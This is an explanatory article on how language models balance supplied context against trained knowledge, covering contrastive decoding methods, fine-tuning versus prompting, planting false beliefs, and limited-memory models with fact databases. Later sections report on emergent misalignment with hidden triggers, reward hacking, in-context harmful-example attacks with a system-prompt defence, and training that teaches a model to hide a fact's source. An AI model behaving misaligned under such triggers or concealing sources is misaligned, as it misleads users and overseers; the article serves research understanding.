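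new p(y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]ᵃ

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log new p(y) = (1 + a) × log p(y | x, c) − a × log p(y | x) + a constant

Logits differ from these logarithms only by a number that is the same for every token, so the method can work directly on logits:

score(y) = (1 + a) × (logit with the passage) − a × (logit without it)

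When a is 0, this is ordinary decoding.

Suppose that only two tokens count, and that without the passage that names London as the capital of France, the logits are 3.0 for "Paris" and 0 for "London". With the passage, they are 2.0 and 1.5. The passage narrows the gap from 3.0 to 0.5, but "Paris" is still ahead.

| a | Score for "Paris" | Score for "London" | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "London" |
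|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 32% | 68% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% | 88% |

"London" becomes more likely than "Paris" once a exceeds 0.2. The model then chooses a token, the software adds it to both versions of the prompt, and the calculation starts again for the next token.

Context-aware decoding helped some models of 2023 much more than others. On questions whose passages had swapped names, LLaMA 30B gave the answer in the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model that had already seen the original questions in training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

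JUICE can also push a model towards the context. Li, Chen and Tong compared it with context-aware decoding on three models. Averaged over five tasks, JUICE scored 66% to 67% and context-aware decoding scored 41% to 51%. But on passages with swapped names, JUICE led by less than 2 points on two of the models and by about 20 on the third. Most of its advantage came from other tasks, such as ending a proverb with an unusual word.

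### Adjusting the balance in both directions

Context-aware decoding can only increase the passage's influence on the output. *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CK-PLUG, which can increase the influence of either the passage or the model's memory, and does so only at tokens where the two seem to conflict.

To find these tokens, CK-PLUG measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, using entropy:

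H = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y), summed over all tokens y

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two tokens are equally probable. The confidence gain is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. In the France example, the model is 95% sure of "Paris" without the passage, which gives an entropy of 0.28. With the passage, the split is 62% to 38% and the entropy is 0.96. The confidence gain is therefore −0.68. A negative value means the passage has made the model less certain, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict.

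For these tokens, it replaces the usual score with a weighted sum:

score(y) = w × log p(y | x) + (1 − w) × log [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At w = 1, the score depends only on memory, and "Paris" gets 95% in the example. At w = 0, it depends only on the change made by the passage, and "London" gets 92%. At w = 0.5, the formula reduces to half of log p(y | x, c), so the tokens keep the order they would have without CK-PLUG. CK-PLUG also excludes tokens that rank low on both parts of the sum, because a token that makes no sense can still have a high ratio.

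Bi, Liu and colleagues tested CK-PLUG with passages that contained swapped names. When Llama 3 8B gave either the memorised answer or the passage's answer, it chose the memorised one 43.5% of the time with ordinary decoding, 9.9% at w = 0 and 71.9% at w = 1. With the test for conflict, the model gave one of these two answers 82.4% of the time at w = 0, about as often as with ordinary decoding. When CK-PLUG skipped the test and adjusted every token, this dropped to 53.8%.

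However, the test can miss conflicts because entropy measures only how certain the model is, not which answer it favors. If a persuasive passage moves the model from 90% sure of "Paris" to 95% sure of "London", the confidence gain is positive and CK-PLUG does nothing.

CK-PLUG can also set w automatically, giving more weight to memory when the passage leaves the model less certain. In the France example, this sets w to 0.78 and gives "Paris" a probability of about 85%. The automatic version brought small gains on ordinary questions with retrieved passages. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 46.7% on questions that need several documents, but fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on fact-checking.

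### Stronger system prompts and other behaviours

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to strengthen the effect of a system prompt rather than a passage. The model runs once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the two runs' logits shows what the operator's prompt contributes, and *a* again sets how much to exaggerate that contribution.

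This helped most when the prompt asked for something that training discourages. When Qwen 2.5 14B was prompted to play a student who is weak at maths, it still solved 91% of the problems. This fell to 31.5% at a = 1 and 11% at a = 2. But a = 2 also reduced its accuracy when playing a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

For instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, a moderate setting worked best. Llama 3.1 8B followed 71.8% of them with ordinary decoding, 80.3% at a = 1 and 76.7% at a = 2. The wording of the prompt also mattered less. Across five wordings of the same instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored from 57% to 64% with ordinary decoding and from 65% to 69% at a = 1.

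In another test, the system prompt limited the model to one field, such as medicine, and told it to refuse other questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Setting | Accepted questions in its field | Refused questions outside it | Refused disguised questions outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default prompt in the second run, a = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
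| Default prompt in the second run, a = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| "Overly helpful" prompt in the second run, a = 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable, but with the default prompt this model refused more than half of them at a = 2. The last row shows a better option, in which the second prompt directly described the unwanted behaviour of an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. The model then accepted nearly all the legitimate questions, but it still answered almost every disguised one.

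Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, built a general method from such pairs of prompts. For any behaviour, the designer writes a positive prompt that asks for it and a negative prompt that asks for the opposite. The score is

score(y) = log p(y | positive prompt) − g × log p(y | negative prompt)

where g sets the strength. At g = 0.5, this puts the tokens in the same order as the earlier formula does at a = 1. To prevent nonsense, PromptCD considers only tokens that are already fairly probable under the positive prompt.

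One example shows why a good prompt may not be enough by itself. A passage stated that the official language of France is English, and the question asked for the language of a French priest's country. A prompt instructing Llama 2 7B to follow the passage raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" was still slightly ahead at 17.6, so the model answered "French". Subtracting the logits that the model produces with a negative prompt can close such a small gap.

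On questions with false passages, PromptCD raised the share of responses containing the passage's answer from 46% to 86% in Mistral 7B, while the best ordinary prompt reached 73%. In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary prompt scored slightly higher than PromptCD (74.4% against 72.7%), but 41% of the responses with that prompt also contained the memorised answer, compared with 7% with PromptCD.

The researchers also used pairs of prompts to make models safer. On attacks designed to draw out harmful text, the share of safe responses rose from 41% to 97% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 10% to 39% in Mistral 7B. Contrasting the two prompts can only strengthen a tendency that the positive prompt already brings out, so the result depends heavily on the model.

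### Damage to answers that were already right

A method that penalises memorised answers can also penalise correct ones. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured this in six open models with up to 14 billion weights. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on false passages. On ordinary passages that agreed with the model's memory, it lowered the score by 2.1 points and made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. One passage stated that Rashida Jones played a character called Zooey Rice. When asked who played Zooey, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding but gave "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. Rashida Jones was already in the model's memory, so the passage added little to the probability of that name.

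The shop's refund rule could cause the same error. Suppose a customer who ordered before March 1, and so still has 30 days, asks about a return. With the policy in the context, the logits are 6.0 for "30" and 5.5 for "14", so the model gives the right answer with a probability of 62%. Without the policy, they are 5 and 3, as in the kettle example. Context-aware decoding at a = 1 then scores "30" at 7 and "14" at 8, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 73%. The method shifts toward "14", even though the policy supports "30", because the model favors "30" more strongly without the policy than with it.

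Lee, Park and Lim reduced the damage by separating the effect of the passage from the effect of the instruction to use it, which context-aware decoding changes together. They compared the full prompt with two others, one with an unrelated passage and one with the opposite instruction. Changing the passage had a much larger effect on the logits. But changing the instruction had its effect mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory, so they could amplify that effect more with little harm to ordinary answers. Their method gained 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and it made 3.7% of right answers wrong. It runs the model three times for each token and took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

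Passages that mention the right subject without answering the question can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a passage, the model correctly answered January 1, 1979. When given a passage about an announcement made in 1978, it changed its answer to 1978, and context-aware decoding gave the same wrong answer.

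At each token, the method chooses between two runs of the model, one with the passage and one without. If the two runs predict nearly the same thing and the run without the passage is confident, the method uses that run. Otherwise, it uses the run with the passage if that run is confident. When neither condition holds, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens, it exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing one run rather than combining them.

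### Access, and knowing which source to trust

All of these methods need more access than a normal user of a commercial model has, and none of them work with a model that returns only text. Context-aware decoding and similar methods need the logits from at least two runs at every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface did not provide these logits. JUICE and the direction found by Minder and colleagues require changing the hidden state during a run, so the designer needs the weights. A designer who runs an open model on their own computers can use any of these methods.

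Even with full access to the model, someone has to decide whether to trust its memory or the supplied passage. The logits show how much a passage changed the model's prediction, but not whether it improved it. In a small test with 100 misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% of the questions correctly without the passages and 29% with them. Tao and Agrawal's method for choosing automatically between memory and passage reached only 31%. Lee, Park and Lim warn that their method makes a model follow false passages too, so a system should check any passages it retrieves from sources outside its control before applying the method.

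The shop can trust its own refund policy, but the context may also contain a message from a customer insisting that the limit is 60 days. If the second run leaves out both texts, context-aware decoding strengthens the customer's claim along with the policy. To strengthen only the policy, the shop has to keep the customer's message in both runs and leave only the policy out of the second.

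## What differs when the same information is trained in instead of supplied

If a model doesn't reliably follow a document in its context, a designer can fine-tune the model on the document instead, as the shop could with its refund policy. Either way, the assistant may correctly tell a customer how many days they have to return a kettle. But experiments with both methods have found large differences in what else the models could answer, how they reacted when someone disputed the information, and how long its effects lasted.

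### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on the statement "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. Models answer such questions easily when the statement is in their context.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts through finetuning and in its context (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). All the facts were invented, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One dataset, created by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the training text always put the name before the description. The test then gave the description and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right name and three wrong ones.

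The model scored close to 100% with the whole dataset in its context, but close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question.

This probably happens because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" makes the description more probable after the name without making the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the context, attention heads can copy from any part of it, so the order matters much less.

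The difference was smaller in a richer dataset, which covered 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced their names and properties with nonsense words. For example, if gruds (dogs) are a type of abmes (mammals), and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), the model should infer that gruds are rony. Supplying the documents still worked better than fine-tuning on them, both for such syllogisms and for reversals. But fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals, possibly because the model could use related facts, as it might guess that eagles are birds after learning that they have wings.

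Context barely helped on one part of this test, where the documents stated only the parent category for some categories and the model had to work out everything else from that. Supplying a text therefore doesn't ensure that a model will draw every conclusion from it.

### Training on inferences

Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a model draw conclusions from the training documents before the fine-tuning. They put the documents in its context, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked one document to the others, and added these texts to the fine-tuning data. The texts contained no new information, but they stated what the documents had only implied. After fine-tuning on them, the model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as it did with the dataset in its context, and it did better in many of the other tests.

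Adding inferences to the training data requires someone to generate the right kinds in advance. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) instead trained a model to make the inferences when it answers. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach it to recall and combine facts in written reasoning. On syllogisms, it did about as well as with all the documents in its context. The skill carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning, whereas adding inferences to the training data for the first set did not help with the second.

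On reversal questions that the model could answer only by guessing and checking, results stayed well below those with the information in context. Asked which celebrity free-diver had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through many names, including those of an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and compared the description it recalled for each with the question. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This method fails if the model never produces the right name or recalls a description wrongly.

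The shop's assistant could have the same problem. After fine-tuning on "orders placed before March 1 have 30 days", it might answer a question about a February order correctly but fail when asked which orders have 30 days.

### Learning one fact after another

The shop will change its rules more than once, so a fine-tuned assistant also has to keep old facts while it learns new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions required the model only to recall a fact, and others to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

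The researchers compared training data that repeated the same statement in two formats with training data that used 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, answered questions about it or described a consequence. Models trained on the repeated statement could often recite a fact without being able to use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the grader accepted any answer containing the fact than when it required the right conclusion. For models trained on the varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

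After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements and 46% if from varied examples. The untrained model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. The true advantage of context is probably smaller than the difference between these scores, because the 91% comes from the more lenient grading and the prompt contained none of the other facts.

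How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers trained the facts that came after it. In a separate experiment, they trained one fact and then ten more. When they trained the ten with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, however it had learned that fact. When they used varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. Training the shop's new delivery rules as repeated statements could therefore damage the model's answers about refunds. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because repeated statements also changed the weights more and the researchers did not control for this.

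The model may still have stored some facts that it could no longer give. In 54 cases, it failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) also distinguishes storing a fact from retrieving it, and reports that the forms of request in a model's earlier training affect how it retrieves new facts. So if the shop trains the model on a new rule to replace an old one, correct answers don't prove that the old rule is gone.

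Training in new facts can also make other answers less reliable. *InstructReplay* (2026) notes that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones and hallucinate more once they have learned them.

### Measuring both methods in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common measure for context and weights. The gain from a piece of information is

gain = log₂ [p(right answer with the information) / p(right answer without it)]

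In the kettle example, supplying the policy raised the probability of "14" from 12% to 98%, a gain of about 3 bits. If fine-tuning on the policy raised it only to 50%, the gain would be about 2 bits.

Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain has the same three parts for both methods:

average gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The information stored is what the context or the new weights contain about the answer. Prior repair is a general correction to the model's expectations. Even a text that contains nothing about the specific answer can provide this correction, for instance by showing that answers should be a number of days. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from the stored information.

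When a text fits in the context window, the model has all of it, so fine-tuning on the same text can do better only to the extent that the model uses the supplied text poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, showed that this poor use lost at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The reversal curse seems to be the opposite case, where the model makes poor use of information in its weights. The weights hold the fact, since the model can give the description after the name, but most of that information goes unused when the model is asked for the name from the description.

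Which method works better also depends on the amount of data. In a test on predicting the air pressure around wing sections, a model trained on 128 designs beat a different model that read the designs in its context. With only 32 designs, the model that used context did better in two of three runs. But the test measured only how well each model predicted answers, not whether it would maintain them.

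### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested what happens when someone challenges the information. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They used three methods:

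- **A system prompt.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct weight editing.** The researchers used AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The model trained on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

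They then measured belief depth, or how closely a planted fact resembles knowledge from ordinary training. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it sticks to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether it represents the fact internally similarly to how it represents true statements.

To test how generally a model applied the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Putting false facts in the system prompt and training on synthetic documents both worked well on such tasks, except with the most implausible facts. Weight editing did poorly.

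Prompted models often gave up the fact when challenged, whereas those trained on synthetic documents usually kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the trained beliefs either. Only the most implausible facts were fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

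The instruction to answer from common sense may exaggerate the difference. For a prompted model, it conflicts with another instruction in the same context, so the test partly measures which instruction the model obeys. The debate is better evidence because it challenges the fact with arguments.

Evidence from inside the model is less clear. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state, to tell true statements from false ones. These probes mostly classified the planted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training documents. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real truths, detected most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones from synthetic documents. But this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, since the difference could come from the synthetic documents'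 wording, which includes more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

### Flexible use and resistance to challenge

Lampinen and colleagues' results favour context, while Slocum and colleagues' favour training, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues tested how flexibly a model could use new facts about invented things, which left it nothing to unlearn. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would hold to new facts, most of which contradicted what it had already learned. In both studies, a prompted fact did well on flexible use, and it did badly only when something in the conversation opposed it.

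The training data also differed. The documents in Lampinen and colleagues' basic fine-tuning left many conclusions unstated. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents described each false fact from many angles, including its consequences. Lampinen and colleagues had added similar inferences to their training data to close the gap. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model still answered direct questions well but used the fact much less in related reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern with far fewer examples.

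The shop mainly needs the assistant to use its refund rule flexibly, which context makes possible. Resistance to argument could be a disadvantage, because an assistant that defends the 30-day rule in an argument will be hard to correct when the rule changes. But an assistant that is given the rule in its prompt may give in to a customer who argues long enough.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the depth of training with the convenience of a prompt. To teach Qwen3-8B to treat any new fact in a special tag as its own knowledge, they trained it on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They counted a response as a success only if it acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the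 success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model with the tag came close to models trained separately on each fact, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. It was still more likely than those models to back down when a user insisted that the fact was wrong. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag raised the success rate, but such training could teach a model to hide the source without changing how it treats the fact. The separately trained models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability.

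### Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning

Training can also change a model's behaviour in situations its examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. When narrow examples of bad behaviour lead to broadly bad behaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment.

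Adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% under the same conditions.

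A prompt's subject can trigger misaligned answers, as well as its format. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good conversations, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

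Training in a belief that makes a bad behaviour seem acceptable may not stop that behaviour from causing broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a grading system) as compatible with good conduct. This did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

Training a model on good examples can make it behave badly in other settings. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on conduct that was right in one setting, then tested where the same conduct was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Checking each training example is therefore not enough to rule out misalignment. Data can also pass on traits that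 nobody can see in it.

Researchers still disagree about how easily emergent misalignment appears and disappears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to reverse it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The effect also varies across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers.

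### Harmful examples in the context

Afonin and colleagues found that bad examples in the context can also cause emergent misalignment, even without changes to the weights. Their prompts presented harmful answers as the assistant's own replies, so it was unclear whether the effect came from the harmful text itself or from prompting the model to continue it.

In August 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Harmful Content Is Not Enough*) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 other questions. When the advice was presented as replies, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. When the same advice was presented as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. For example, when a user felt isolated after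 moving abroad, the model that had seen the advice as replies recommended cutting off the user's social support, while the one that had seen it as documents suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

The researchers then changed the presentation step by step, using the financial advice.

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
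| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

A question-and-answer format alone had no effect if the prompt labelled the answers as bad examples. The instruction to continue was harmless when the advice was safe. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a cue to treat it as a pattern to follow.

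The source of the text mattered for some models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared in its own messages, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a tool. When instructed to continue, Gemini copied harmful answers whether they appeared in its own earlier messages or in a tool's output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between replies and documents. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, although Rao and colleagues had misaligned a Qwen model by fine-tuning it on similar financial advice. A model that resists bad examples in its context may therefore still be affected by training on them.

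A system prompt can also prevent the effect. When the user's message contained both the harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, Gemini gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. It gave none in 105 responses to each version of the attack when a system prompt marked that text as untrusted evidence. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around this defence.

If the shop puts old customer chats in the prompt as examples of how to reply, the assistant may therefore copy their faults. Presenting the chats as records to consult is less risky.

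### What ends when the text is gone

Starting a new conversation ends the effect of a supplied fact or bad example, including in-context emergent misalignment, unless the software reloads the same text. Deleting only the examples may not be enough, because the model's own bad answers can remain in the conversation, though these answers are probably a smaller risk. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a history of harmful answers with no instruction to continue them led to misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time.

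Trained effects persist after the conversation ends, and further training may only hide them. For example, the code still triggered bad behaviour after training on 10,000 good examples. Restoring a saved copy of the weights removes such effects more reliably.

Sutradhar and Roger's model falls between these cases. Its tendency to accept whatever is in the tag is permanent, but each fact is meant to influence the model only while it is in the tag. Whether this works depends on how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest of three settings, the trained model acted on a false fact only when the fact was in the tag, but at the two higher settings it also did so when there was no tag.

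## Keeping facts out of the weights

A developer who wants to remove a fact from a trained model has few good options, since further training may only hide it. Some researchers therefore try to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They train a model to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them, or they filter the training data to remove a whole subject, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon.

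### Why RAG does not separate facts from weights

RAG adds text to the context but removes nothing from the weights. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and deletes its page from the document collection. The assistant may still recommend the kettle if the model was pretrained on reviews of it. Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system similarly relied on its weights to answer some questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

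The problem is more serious with personal data. A company can delete a former customer's address from its records in seconds, but a model that memorised the address in training may still reveal it.

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to solve this by changing pretraining. Their Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) learns to fetch specific facts from a database while it writes. An early preprint, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), called the design a "Large Memory" model.

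To show which facts should move to the database, the preprint uses a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth, the town where he was born and his mother's name. Writing such a sentence takes general knowledge, such as that people are born on a date, in a place and to a mother. This knowledge belongs in the weights because it is useful in many other sentences, while the specific facts about Napoleon can go in the database because they are useful in very few.

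### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues built their models in four steps:

1. **Annotation.** GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents and wrote each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. After filtering out the worst 10% of these annotations, the researchers used the rest to train a smaller model, which annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
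2. **Database.** They collected all the annotated facts, which gave 54.6 million entries.
3. **Pretraining.** They trained new models on the annotated text, but excluded the values returned by lookups from the training loss.
4. **Use.** When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query, and the software inserts the answer from the database.

The third step is what discourages memorisation. In the annotated text, each lookup comes just before the fact: "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769." The training loss, which pretraining tries to make as small as possible, is

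L(θ) = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens xₜ

In ordinary pretraining, every mₜ is 1. In an LMLM, mₜ is 0 for the date inside the brackets, so training does not teach the model to predict it. The model still learns to write the query, because mₜ is 1 for "Napoleon, Birth Date".

The date outside the brackets also counts towards the loss, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the lookup gives the date a probability of 0.1%. This adds 6.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and training changes the weights to make the date more probable. If the lookup raises the probability to 95%, the date adds only 0.05, so memorising it would reduce the loss very little.

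In use, the model writes text as usual until it produces a marker that opens a lookup, followed by an entity and a relation. As in RAG, the software searches for the entry most similar to the query, so "Napoleon, Date of Birth" can find one stored under "Birth Date". The software puts the value into the context, and the model continues writing. If no entry is similar enough, the software can detect that the lookup failed. An ordinary RAG model would typically fall back on its memory with no such signal.

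### Small models with a large database

The researchers compared LMLMs with ordinary models on three tests. FactScore measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing fact in short statements. The version of PopQA they used contains questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
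| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 21.1% | 47.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models of the same size, because both trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also did about equally well on five tests of general language understanding, so moving facts out of the weights did not seem to damage other abilities. The larger models had no database and trained on much broader text than the Wikipedia articles that suit the factual tests. The LMLM nearly matched Llama 2 7B in factual precision, but this doesn't show that it is as capable in other ways.

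Zhao and colleagues also compared an LMLM with RAG, using models with 355 million weights. The RAG system, which received four Wikipedia articles per question, scored 20.1% on FactScore and 37.5% on PopQA, while the LMLM scored 23.9% and 52.0%. On T-REx, RAG scored higher, at 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because that test's statements come word for word from Wikipedia and are easy to find there. The RAG system used GPT-2, and models of that size often use retrieved text poorly, so the result may not hold for current models. Designers can combine the two methods, using RAG for long explanations and lookups for exact names and dates.

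The LMLM's weights still contained some facts. With the database switched off, its T-REx score fell only to 38.5%, though some of those answers may be guesses. For example, one statement describes Jaideep Sahni as "an Indian" and leaves his profession for the model to fill in. A model can get "actor" right without having stored any facts about him. On FactScore, the LMLM without its database scored 12.8%, only slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0%. An ordinary model this small memorises few biographical facts, so the test can't show much about how many facts the new training method kept out of the weights.

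### Facts that do not fit an entry

A format with an entity, a relation and a value works well for birthdays and capitals. It works less well for the shop's refund rule, which depends on the order date. Staff could split the rule into two entries, "refund period for orders before March 1" and "refund period for orders from March 1", but a search for similar wording might return the wrong one. An explanation of why the shop changed the rule would not fit the format.

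*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the three-part format. Its database stores short pieces of text copied from documents, and the model uses its hidden state as the query. In training, each stored fact came with a question it answers. The model learned to produce similar hidden states at the end of the question and at the point in a document where the fact belongs.

This made it possible to go beyond Wikipedia to general web text, and the largest database had about 2.2 billion entries. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, a version with 360 million weights scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. SimpleQA normally tests what models can recall without searching, so this again compares a small model with a database to large models without one.

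The new format makes the model's behaviour harder to inspect because the query is now a list of numbers. When a lookup returns the wrong fact, staff can see the result but can no longer read the query. People can still read and edit the stored facts, and each one links to its source document.

### Deleting a fact from a database and from weights

Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. A simple method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text to make it less probable. Other methods train the model to give evasive answers, or disturb its hidden state when the unwanted subject comes up. All of these methods, like direct editing of single facts, change weights that the model also uses for other things.

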